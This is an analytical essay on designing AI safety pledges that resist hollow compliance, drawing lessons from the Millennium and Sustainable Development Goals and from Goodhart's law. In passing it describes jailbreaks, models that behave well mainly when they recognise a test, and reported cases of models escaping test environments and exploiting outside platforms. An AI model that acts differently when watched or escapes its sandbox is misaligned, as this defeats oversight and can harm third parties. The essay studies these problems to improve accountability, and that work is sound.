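# Designing measurable AI safety commitments that resist hollow compliance

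## How development goals and AI safety pledges are built

A measurable AI safety commitment is a public promise, by a company or a government, that an outsider can check against a number. Since 2023, AI companies have promised to test their models at fixed intervals, to devote a stated share of their computing power to safety research, and to hold back models that have certain dangerous capabilities. Several governments have written parts of these promises into law. But a company can reach the promised number without reducing the danger. This is called hollow compliance, and it differs from misreporting, where the number itself is false.

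The oldest of these AI promises are only about three years old, but international development has a longer record. Since 2000, UN members have run two large systems of numerical promises on poverty, health and schooling: the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which ended in 2015, and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which run to 2030. Statisticians have written a good deal about which of the numerical targets worked.

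### Goals, targets and indicators

Both systems have three layers. A goal names a broad aim. A target is the level governments promise to reach, usually by a set date. An indicator is the quantity somebody measures to judge whether they reached it.

Child mortality is an example of all three. The UN Millennium Project's *Goals, targets and indicators* gives the full original list, in which Goal 4 is to reduce child mortality. Target 5, under that goal, is to cut the under-five mortality rate by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015. The target has three indicators: the under-five mortality rate, the infant mortality rate, and the share of one-year-olds immunised against measles. The 1990 value is the baseline, from which progress is measured. A country with 90 under-five deaths per 1,000 live births in 1990 had to get down to 30 by 2015.

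The mortality rate is an outcome measure, which describes what the promise is meant to change. Measles immunisation is a proxy, an indicator that stands in for something harder to measure. Vaccines save children, but a country could vaccinate every infant and still lose many to malaria or diarrhoea. The same list also includes effort measures, which count inputs such as money, staff or hours. Indicator 33, for example, is aid from rich countries as a percentage of their national income, which would be the same even if all the aid were wasted.

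The Millennium Development Goals came from the Millennium Declaration, which world leaders agreed in September 2000. A UN team under Michael Doyle picked out 18 of its commitments, labelled them targets and grouped them under eight goals. McArthur, in *The Declaration of the Millennium Development Goals*, counts ten of the 18 as quantitative, nine of them due in 2015 and one, on slum dwellers, in 2020. The targets later grew to 21, after a further summit in 2005. The Declaration mostly did not specify a baseline year. UN officials chose 1990, partly because many countries did not yet have data for 2000 and partly because the earlier start made the targets easier to reach. Experts from the UN and other agencies proposed the indicators, 48 at first. The governments that had made the commitments never negotiated these, and McArthur, who worked on the UN's Millennium Project, insists that the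 indicators lack the political standing of the targets.

The gap between setting goals and being able to measure them widened with the SDGs. All 193 UN member states adopted 17 goals and 169 targets in 2015, before anyone had settled how to measure them. *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026) is a review by IAEG-SDGs, the expert group that selects the indicators. The group had nine months to build a framework and could not change the targets, only about 30 per cent of which gave an explicit numerical level. When the UN Statistical Commission adopted the framework in 2017, 83 of its 230 indicators had no internationally established method of measurement. By 2020, no indicator in the framework lacked one.

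As of November 2025, the framework had 234 indicators. For 165 of them, at least half the countries in every relevant region regularly produce data. Another 61 have an agreed method but less data, and 8 are a mix of the two. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* explains that the official list has 251 entries because thirteen indicators appear under more than one target. Target 3.2, which now covers child mortality, replaces the earlier two-thirds cut with a fixed level for every country of 25 or fewer deaths per 1,000 live births by 2030. A fixed level needs no baseline, but a country at 100 must improve far more than a country at 26 to meet it.

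Most of the raw figures come from national statistical offices. For each SDG indicator, an international "custodian agency" writes the method, compiles comparable figures and validates its estimates with the country concerned. During the MDG years the agencies led, with UNICEF and the World Health Organization covering child mortality. The SDGs moved the lead to the countries, and IAEG-SDGs record some early friction over who owned which number. Under both systems, somebody outside the ministry responsible for child health handles the figure before it reaches the global database. That is at least a start on verification, which means having a reported number checked by someone who does not gain from its being high.

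### From voluntary promises to law

AI safety pledges began as promises with almost no numbers. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more joined that September. Among other things, they promised internal and external red-teaming before releasing their models, in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. The commitments did not specify how much red-teaming to do. The companies have kept these promises unevenly. They said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026.

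The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework had to state thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below these thresholds. These commitments are voluntary too, and every signatory sets its own thresholds.

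Some companies already had frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and has rewritten it several times since. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own days before the Seoul summit. All three make conditional promises. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what the companies have promised, argues that although people disagree about how dangerous AI is, a company can still commit to a response "as a function of warning signs". In a template from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the sample "unacceptable" tier for cyber offence starts with a model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously at a given level of sophistication. The template also calls for developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the tests.

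Europe was the first to back AI safety pledges with legal duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and attack. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns those duties into procedures. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can show that they comply with the Act by following it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

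Nearly all the numbers in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) are deadlines rather than limits on how much risk a model may pose. A company must send the EU's AI Office an updated risk report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It has two days to report a model's part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

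Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against these providers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can demand information or access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

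California took a different route with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must write and publish their own safety framework and report critical incidents, and the state can fine a company that fails to follow its framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the bargain behind the law. The state trusts developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the means to check what developers say. An obvious weakness is that a company can make compliance easier by writing a vague framework.

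New York's RAISE Act is close to the Californian model. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. The act requires safety plans, transparency reports and notice of incidents within 72 hours. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's law, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first from a US state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty and the duty to have a safety framework do not begin until January 2028, a year after the law's disclosure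 and whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California may go further. It has passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observes that no state law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. On 18 November the state published recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, and power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not law, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents them as next steps.

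### Three kinds of AI pledge

Where AI pledges do contain a number, it is usually a count of evaluations, an amount of effort or a threshold.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a scored set of hacking exercises. In the first version of its framework, in December 2023, OpenAI pledged to run evaluations whenever a model's "effective compute" had more than doubled. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A sixteenfold increase, or four doublings, would therefore require about four rounds of tests. An outsider who knew the compute figures could check whether those rounds took place.

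The count is a poor measure of how hard anyone tried, which matters a lot with AI models. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability during a test by giving it tools, more time to reason, better prompts, extra training or several attempts. If a model solves a task on 20 per cent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The same model can therefore look weak or fairly capable on the same task, depending on how many attempts the tester allows. For this reason, the EU's Code requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what a real attacker could manage. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this rule with the companies' actual practice.

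Pledges of effort promise an input, such as a set number of hours of red-teaming. The best-known is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

A threshold pledge is a promise to add safeguards, delay or stop if a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI pledged not to release a model that could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat unless safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. The pledge contains no figures, so someone has to decide which test measures "meaningful help" and what score meets the threshold.

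A round of testing and a share of computing power measure effort, like aid as a share of national income. A threshold is closer to the danger because it depends on what the model can do. It is still a proxy, since harm also depends on who gets access to the model, which safeguards work and how well society can defend itself. None of these pledges has an outcome indicator for AI comparable to the under-five mortality rate for child health.

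### Countries and companies

That missing indicator is one of several differences that limit how much of the experience with development goals applies to AI safety pledges. Another is who makes the promise. The SDGs are not legally binding, but 193 countries report on them, and most have a statistical office whose job is to collect data even when the results are unwelcome to the government. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and they compete with one another, keep much of what they know secret, and mostly run and report their own tests. The EU's Code requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exceptions for companies that have already shown the model to be comparably safe or could not secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

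AI safety pledges also have to keep up with faster change than development goals do. The MDGs ran for 15 years, and the SDG indicators get a comprehensive review about every five years, but an AI test can become outdated between one model and the next. Ziosi and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench a useless rule if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that regulation should start with required transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That seems right for regulation, but it does not settle what companies should put in their own pledges, which they can revise at any time.

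The hardest difference to get around is statistical. Enough children die for the death rate to be measured precisely. With 4,000 deaths in a random sample of 100,000 births, the sampling error is only about one death per thousand either way. AI commitments are largely about events that have not happened. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Suppose advanced models ran for 30 model-years without a catastrophe. If the yearly chance per model were p, the probability of this record would be (1 − p)³⁰, which is below 5 per cent only when p is above roughly 0.095. The record would therefore rule out little more than a yearly risk above about one in ten per model.

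The development record is therefore a better guide to how people behave once their promise has a number attached than to where to set an AI threshold. Lesser incidents may supply some of the missing evidence. The Governor of California cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A regulator can count such cases, but for the first few years a rising count may only mean that companies have started to report them.

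## What hollow compliance is and why it happens

A count can mislead even when every entry in it is true. Suppose an AI company pledges that before each release it will find and fix ten jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The staff find one, reword it nine times, block all ten versions and report ten fixes. Anyone who tries a different trick can still get past the safeguards.

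Compliance with a safety promise is hollow when three conditions hold. First, the company has not changed the promise since making it. Second, the company has met the promise as worded, by an honest count. Third, the work included in that count has left the risk roughly where it would have been without the work. The definition applies regardless of what the company intended.

### How it differs from other failures

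The same invented pledge can go wrong in several other ways.

| Outcome | What happens | Target reached? | Reported number true? | Did the work reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real compliance | The company fixes ten unrelated jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hollow compliance | It fixes one jailbreak in ten wordings | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Open breach | It stops after two fixes, releases the model and admits it | No | Yes | Barely |
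| Misreporting | It fixes four and reports ten | No | No | Partly |
| Honest failure | It tries hard, fixes seven and reports seven | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Lowering the promise | It rewrites the pledge to four, then fixes four | Only the new one | Yes | Partly |

An auditor who compares the company's report with its records will catch misreporting, such as the inflated vaccination figures that some governments have submitted. But the auditor would pass the hollow case, because the records do contain ten entries and ten fixes. Only someone who knows enough about jailbreaks would see that all ten entries are essentially the same jailbreak. The MDG drinking-water target had a similar weakness, since it counted people with an "improved" source whether or not the water was clean.

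A company that lowers its promise technically keeps its word each time, so a reader has to know the old wording to notice.

Outsiders may treat open breach and honest failure alike because both leave the company short of its target. If a company that fixes seven jailbreaks after a serious effort gets the same headlines as one that stopped at two, the team stuck at seven has a good reason to reach its target of ten by counting three rewordings of jailbreaks it already fixed. A fair amount of hollow compliance probably starts this way, with people who meant to do the work and ran out of time.

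### Cases that test the definition

Suppose the company blocks ten rewordings of a prompt that draws out advice on making a pathogen. In the same month, the firms that sell synthetic DNA start screening every order, which makes the advice much less dangerous. The company has met its target and the risk has fallen, but the compliance is hollow because the fixes did nothing to reduce the risk. An observer who only compared the risk before and after would credit the pledge and might recommend it to other companies.

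Compliance can be real even when overall risk rises. For example, a company might fix ten serious, unrelated jailbreaks, but its new model is riskier overall because it knows far more biology than the last one. The right comparison is with the same model without the fixes, which would have been even more dangerous.

Another company would have fixed the ten jailbreaks even without its pledge. The pledge was redundant, but the public still learns something true about the model from the published count. The definition therefore compares the outcome with what would have happened without the work, rather than without the pledge.

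In the last case, the staff act in good faith. They use an automated tool to generate attacks and fix ten that look different. Months later, an outside researcher shows that all ten exploited the same weakness. The compliance was hollow because users of the pledge were relying on protection that did not exist. Something similar has happened with tests of what models can do. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* reports that OpenAI disclosed that several standard tests had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data. When this happens, some of a model's gains on a test may reflect familiarity with the questions.

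Hollow compliance can also arise less visibly, when managers forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and start treating it as the goal (Manheim, 2020, *Building Less Flawed Metrics*). For example, a safety team that has reported jailbreak counts for two years may sincerely believe that a higher count means a safer model.

Most real cases will be mixed. If six of the ten fixes are distinct and equally serious, and the other four are rewordings, the company has delivered about 60 per cent of what its count suggests.

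### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The usual explanation for hollow compliance is Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about British monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, helped show that the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, because it implied that interest rates alone could control the money supply. The limits ended in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for £M3, the broad measure of money the Bank preferred.

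Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, largely blames the change of rules, which freed banks to compete for deposits. They bid so hard that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Critics blamed lax policy instead. Either way, a narrower measure, M1, remained stable in Britain. In most developed countries, the measure the central bank had chosen almost always went wrong most badly.

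Goodhart made the observation in a footnote to a 1975 conference paper, which he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) words it as the claim that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds a qualification that most later users have dropped. The law concerns regularities that are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In the British case, the lending limits were one of those institutions.

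The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is broader. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the auditing of British universities.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the harder people will try to corrupt the number, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it should be tracking. This is known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police departments solved. Under pressure to raise it, some police and prosecutors made justice worse by offering burglars lighter sentences for confessing to additional unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some they had not committed, which improved the figure.

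Campbell's law fits safety pledges better than Goodhart's original law does. The banks in 1972 were seeking business under new rules and had no particular interest in the money supply measure £M3, whereas an AI company knows which number its critics will check.

### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people tend to group together under Goodhart's law. The mechanisms often occur together, but each needs a different fix.

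Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. If a score equals the true quality plus random noise, choosing the highest score means choosing partly for luck. Suppose a company tests ten candidate safeguards and ships the one that blocks the most attacks in the test. The true blocking rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the test error has the same standard deviation, and both follow a bell curve. On average, the winner will score about 4.4 points above the mean, but its true blocking rate will be only about 2.2 points above it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric, although more test runs would make it smaller.

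Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a metric beyond the range where people have found it reliable. For example, good behaviour in tests is decent evidence of good behaviour elsewhere among AI models that cannot tell a test from ordinary use. But frontier models can sometimes recognise a test, so a company that keeps selecting for near-perfect behaviour scores could end up with a model that behaves well mainly when it recognises a test.

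Causal Goodhart occurs when a regulator notices that two things go together and requires one of them, which breaks the connection. It can happen without noise or bad faith. Suppose companies with long safety reports have fewer incidents because large safety teams both write more and catch more problems. If the regulator then requires 100 pages from every company, those with tiny teams will produce 100 pages too, and readers will no longer learn much about safety from a report's length.

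In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims games the measure. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. If an AI company paid its engineers for every jailbreak they fixed, they might leave easy holes in early versions. In a documented corporate case, Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

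### The cheapest way to comply

These mechanisms don't explain when hollow compliance will win out over real compliance, but a model from economics can help companies and regulators predict it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

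A much simpler version is enough for a safety pledge. Let *e* be the weeks a company spends on real safety work and *g* the weeks it spends on work that only lifts the indicator. The indicator is

m = a·e + b·g

where *a* and *b* are the points that each kind of work earns per week. Risk reduction depends on *e* alone. In the jailbreak example, a week might be enough to find and fix one new jailbreak or to reword and block two old ones, so a = 1 and b = 2. Every week costs the same.

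With a target of 10, the company can comply with ten weeks of real work or five weeks of rewording. Rewording alone takes the least time (g = 5, e = 0). If critics call the pledge weak and the company doubles the target to 20, it will spend ten weeks on rewording instead of five, and the public will be no safer.

Now suppose an outside expert strikes out most of the rewordings, so that a week of rewording earns only half a point and b falls to 0.5. Reaching 10 points by rewording would take twenty weeks. Real work takes ten, so the company does the real work, giving e = 10 and g = 0.

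The general condition follows from the cost of a single point. If a week of real work costs *k* and a week of hollow work costs *h*, a point costs k/a the real way and h/b the hollow way. Costs and returns are constant, so a company that only wants to comply puts everything into the cheaper one. It does the real work when

k/a < h/b

and its total bill is the target multiplied by the smaller of the two. The target itself does not appear in the condition. Raising it makes a sound pledge more demanding, but it cannot repair a hollow one.

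Checking changes the inequality by lowering *b*, and shared testing tools could change it by lowering *k*. A fine raises *h*. If checkers catch a hollow week with probability *p* and the fine is *F*, then h = 1 + pF. With b = 2, the company switches to real work only if pF is greater than 1. If checkers catch one hollow week in five, the fine for each caught week has to exceed the cost of five weeks' work. A voluntary pledge seems unlikely to impose a penalty that large, because its only penalty is embarrassment.

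### What the linear form leaves out

The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that the hundredth rewording is as easy as the first. In practice, easy rewordings run out, and so do easy real fixes. We can model this simply by setting the total cost to e²/2 + g²/2, so that each additional week of either kind costs more than the last. The company then divides its time so that the next point costs the same either way, which happens when e/a = g/b.

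| | Constant costs | Rising costs |
|---|---|---|
| Target 10, b = 2 | e = 0, g = 5, total cost 5 | e = 2, g = 4, total cost 10 |
| Target 20, b = 2 | e = 0, g = 10, total cost 10 | e = 4, g = 8, total cost 40 |
| Target 10, b = 0.5 | e = 10, g = 0, total cost 10 | e = 8, g = 4, total cost 40 |

With rising costs, even a badly designed pledge produces some safety, and doubling the target produces more. But in either column, checking the target costs the company the same as doubling it, and with rising costs, checking produces twice as much real work.

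The model also assumes that the company will comply. Suppose breaking the pledge would cost it 8 in bad publicity. Under constant costs, it would comply with a hollow pledge at a cost of 5 but break a checked one that cost 10. Better checking can therefore replace hollow compliance with an open breach or a weaker promise, though the public would at least be able to see what had happened.

A more worrying omission is the safety work that companies do without any pledge, because they fear lawsuits or because their staff care about it. Since *e* starts from zero, the model leaves out the possibility that a badly designed pledge can displace this work. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate such displacement with a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care goes into it. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed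 fee and does not mind how they are divided between speed and care. Once the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends all the hours on speed. If a careless job is worthless, the best contract has no bonus.

That result relies on the strong assumptions that hours are fully interchangeable and that the job is worth nothing without care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that rewards should be stronger where the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, as might happen if fixing known jailbreaks taught engineers how to find new ones. Still, a safety team with a quota could easily drop the slow, open-ended research that nobody counts, and the company would then be less safe than if it had promised nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design suggests a partial remedy: give the measurable and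 unmeasurable tasks to different people. A company could make one team responsible for the quota and ensure that another spends no time on it.

Finally, the model assumes the company knows which of its work is real, but the team whose ten jailbreaks turned out to be one didn't know. Checking helps in this case too, but by informing the company rather than deterring it.

### Does every measure fail once it becomes a target?

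Taken literally, Strathern's sentence would make measurable safety commitments pointless. The argument for it goes roughly like this. No indicator captures everything about a goal. Once a number has consequences, people want to raise it with as little effort as they can, and there is always an easier way to do that than by serving the goal. Under enough pressure, somebody will find that way, and the measure will fail.

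Issues in Science and Technology comes close to this position on AI, treating the decay of metrics under enough pressure as inevitable. It calls measurement unstable rather than useless. Its proposals include using several metrics that constrain one another and setting an expiry date for every major evaluation framework.

Some indicators do capture the goal. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, notes that the number of smallpox infections is a very good measure of progress against smallpox, and that a thermostat both measures and targets temperature without trouble. The problem Goodhart identified came from targeting the money supply as a stand-in for prices and economic activity. Many central banks now target inflation itself. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies adds that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's 1989 central banking law, which began modern inflation targeting,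 so he can hardly have opposed targets in general.

Davies concludes that a target should be the thing people care about rather than something they believe is correlated with it. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow for AI catastrophes, which nobody can count in advance. It is also not quite enough, because people can tamper with even a direct measurement. A tenant who wants more heat could hold an ice pack to the thermostat, which would then misread the room's temperature. Thermostats mostly work because few people do this and because a landlord can lock the box. Davies accepts that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described.

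The weakest premise is that hollow compliance is always easier than real compliance. In the model, this means assuming that h/b is always less than k/a, which isn't guaranteed. A central bank that wanted to fake its inflation figure would usually have to corrupt a separate statistics office, which is difficult and risky. Similarly, if the target is ten fixes and an outside expert rejects rewordings, the easiest way to meet it is to make ten real fixes.

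The argument also uses "fail" to mean both losing some information and no longer being worth using, but a measure can do the first without the second. The winning safeguard in the earlier example was only half as good as its score suggested, but it was still 2.2 points better than the average candidate. Sometimes the loss can be corrected. Hennessy and Goodhart consider people who inflate the figures that go into a published scoring formula. If a figure has weight β in the formula and inflating it by x costs (c/2)·x², everyone inflates it by β/c and gains β²/c in score. A statistician who knows c can subtract β²/c from every score and predict as accurately as before.

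This correction is of limited use for a safety pledge. It requires knowing how hard it is to manipulate the score, and rival AI companies are unlikely to find it equally hard or to disclose how hard it is. The correction also restores only the accuracy of the score. Companies would still waste effort on inflating their figures, while a regulator who wants safer models needs them to spend that effort on safety.

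AI strengthens the premise about pressure most. Developers routinely train on evaluation results and choose between versions of a model by their scores, and a model can pick up a trick for passing the test that none of them intended. Issues in Science and Technology goes too far in arguing that results feed directly into what a model learns, so that no human has to discover the trick and put it into practice, because taking a test does not normally change a model. Still, hollow compliance is likely to get easier over time, particularly when the test is public and never changes. A pledge that satisfies the condition when a company signs it may therefore no longer do so after the company has released newer models.

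Designers therefore need to measure how much effort gaming a metric takes compared with real compliance, and to repeat the measurement from time to time. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people could game a metric before they adopt it. For the jailbreak pledge, a company could go further and give a few engineers a week to produce as many fixes that count toward the pledge as possible without making the model safer, while a second group fixes real jailbreaks. If the first group produces more fixes that count, the pledge needs a different indicator or a stricter check before anyone debates whether the target should be ten or twenty.

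## What a number adds to a promise

Many promises contain nothing to count, so designers have no indicator to check for loopholes. SDG Target 16.1 is to "significantly reduce all forms of violence and related death rates everywhere". If a country's murder rate falls from 10 per 100,000 people to 9, its government can call that significant, and nobody can prove otherwise. Target 3.2 leaves much less room for argument because it sets a limit of 25 child deaths per 1,000 live births by 2030. A country with 27 that year will have missed the target.

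### Targets first, indicators later

Like 16.1, most SDG targets do not set a level to reach; only about 30 per cent do. The IAEG-SDGs points out that this makes it hard even to agree on how the world is doing. The UN, the EU's statistical office and a research network all assess progress, but their results can differ because they have no common method for judging it when a target has no number or baseline.

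Statisticians had warned about this. In 2013 a UN team advised that targets should be quantifiable and have deadlines wherever possible, with levels based on past trends. Statisticians also sent the negotiators 29 technical notes but had no formal role in the decisions. Once governments had agreed on the targets, nobody reopened them, because doing so could have upset the political balance of the deal.

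The expert group choosing the indicators started from 304 proposals and hoped to end up with one per target. This proved impossible because many targets cover several things at once. Three rounds of consultation brought in more than 12,000 comments. Politics also returned to the process when some governments told their statisticians to oppose sensitive indicators, and some international agencies enlisted national ministries to argue for indicators whose methods worried the group.

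Koerber, in *Eyes on the data*, finds that this process left flaws in the framework itself. Some parts of the targets have no indicator, some indicators measure something other than what the target describes, and some effectively change the target. Koerber blames a conflict between politicians, who want indicators they can use, and statisticians, who want accurate ones. The study also argues that these flaws are an important reason the SDGs are off track, but that is harder to establish. Koerber worked mainly from the UN Statistical Commission's meetings, submissions to the 2020 review and the indicators themselves. These sources can show that people fought over the indicators, but not that better indicators would have led to faster progress.

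### Three tiers of readiness

In 2016 the expert group began to sort the indicators by whether anyone could actually measure them.

| Tier | Meaning | At adoption, 2017 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Agreed method, and regular data for at least half the countries and half the population in every relevant region | 83 | 165 |
| II | Agreed method, but countries do not regularly produce data | 59 | 61 |
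| III | No internationally agreed method yet | 83 | 0 |
| Mixed | Parts of the indicator belong in different tiers | 5 | 8 |

To get an indicator out of Tier III, the international agency responsible for it worked with countries and outside experts to write and test a method. The agency then asked the expert group to reclassify the indicator. The group dealt with almost 100 such requests between 2017 and 2019, and by 2020 Tier III was empty. In a general review that year, the group could also adjust indicators that had proved unworkable. This was fast for official statisticians, who usually take years to agree on a single standard.

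However, an indicator can leave Tier III without any country collecting the data. For the goals on gender equality, cities, climate and peace, less than 30 per cent of the data needed to show a trend exist, even though two data points since 2015 are enough. Some of the more complicated indicators still rely on proxies. A lack of money is part of the problem. A 2016 estimate put the cost of producing the Tier I and II indicators in 144 low- and middle-income countries at nearly $3 billion a year, and most of the extra funding that countries expected never arrived.

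AI companies and regulators could use the same labels. The EU Code's deadline for reporting a death linked to a model is close to Tier I, because anyone with the two dates can check it. OpenAI's pledge about "meaningful help" with biological threats is closer to Tier III, because it has no agreed test. Labels would at least show readers that the two promises are not equally firm. But the UN system took about three years to empty Tier III, and an AI company may release several generations of models in that time.

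### Did progress speed up after 2000?

A target that people can check may still change nothing. The MDGs are a better test of this than the SDGs because the MDG period is over. But almost every country adopted the MDGs at the same time, so researchers have no comparison group of similar countries without them. They have mostly compared the years before 2000 with the years after.

Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, looked for the year in which each trend changed. The study covers 19 MDG indicators with enough data between 1990 and 2010, and its model can be written as

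log y = a + b·t + c·D + d·S

where y is the indicator and t is the year. D changes from 0 to 1 in the year when the trend breaks, and S counts the years since then. The coefficient b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is the change in the trend. Friedman tried each possible break year from 1992 to 2008 and kept the one that fitted the data best. A break in 2001 or later could be due to the MDGs. An earlier one could not, because a cause has to come before its effect.

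Friedman ran the analysis four times, for poor countries alone and for a broader group, each with and without countries that had an unusually large influence on the results. About half the indicators showed no change in pace, and about a third, including infant and under-five mortality, sped up before 2001. The burden of debt payments was the only indicator that sped up after 2000 in all four analyses.

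*Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017) reached a much more favourable result. It compared how quickly each indicator improved before and after the MDGs in a core sample of 154 developing countries. For deaths, it also calculated how many more people would have died if the old pace had continued. Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* updated the figures and estimated that between 20.9 million and 30.3 million additional lives were saved, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. At least 74 million more children finished primary school. Results for hunger, water and sanitation were mixed, and environmental indicators did not systematically improve faster than before.

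These two sets of results can be reconciled. Suppose a country's child mortality fell by 1 per cent a year until 1997 and by 4 per cent a year from then to 2015. Friedman's method would find the break in 1997 and rule out the MDGs as its cause. McArthur and Rasmussen's method would compare the 4 per cent after 2000 with the average for 1990 to 2000, which is only 1.9 per cent, and give a large estimate of lives saved. With their alternative baseline of 1996 to 2001, that average would be 3.4 per cent and the estimate would be far smaller.

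The estimate of children's lives saved ranges from 9.7 million to 18.7 million, and the lower figure comes from the later baseline. Some of the improvement was therefore probably under way before the MDGs existed.

McArthur and Rasmussen object to looking for the year of the break. If progress started to speed up in 1996 and settled at twice its old rate by 2005, the new rate needs explaining. They also criticise the use of HIV prevalence as an indicator. In the 2000s, new programmes gave millions of people drugs that kept them alive with the virus. Each survivor still counts toward prevalence, so the indicator largely fails to reflect one of the period's biggest successes. Both criticisms of the method seem right to me, but neither shows that the MDGs caused the improvement.

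They do not make this claim themselves. They did not test for causation, and they disclose that McArthur managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised the UN on how to achieve the goals.

Friedman found that progress on some MDG indicators sped up before 2001. This does not count against targets in general either, because earlier campaigns with their own targets may have contributed. Many MDG indicators came from UN conferences in the 1990s, and the 1990 World Summit for Children had already set ten-year goals for children's health. Nearly all of Friedman's nine comparison indicators, such as crop production and military spending, showed no change in pace.

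The differences among the MDGs are more informative than the overall total. Child mortality and access to drinking water both had numerical targets, but in the 2017 estimates about 99 million fewer people had access to improved water than if the 1990s trend had continued. Health also had much new money and new institutions, including the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which made its first grants in 2003. The most plausible reading is that a numerical target does little by itself but helps when an organisation with money makes meeting it its job.

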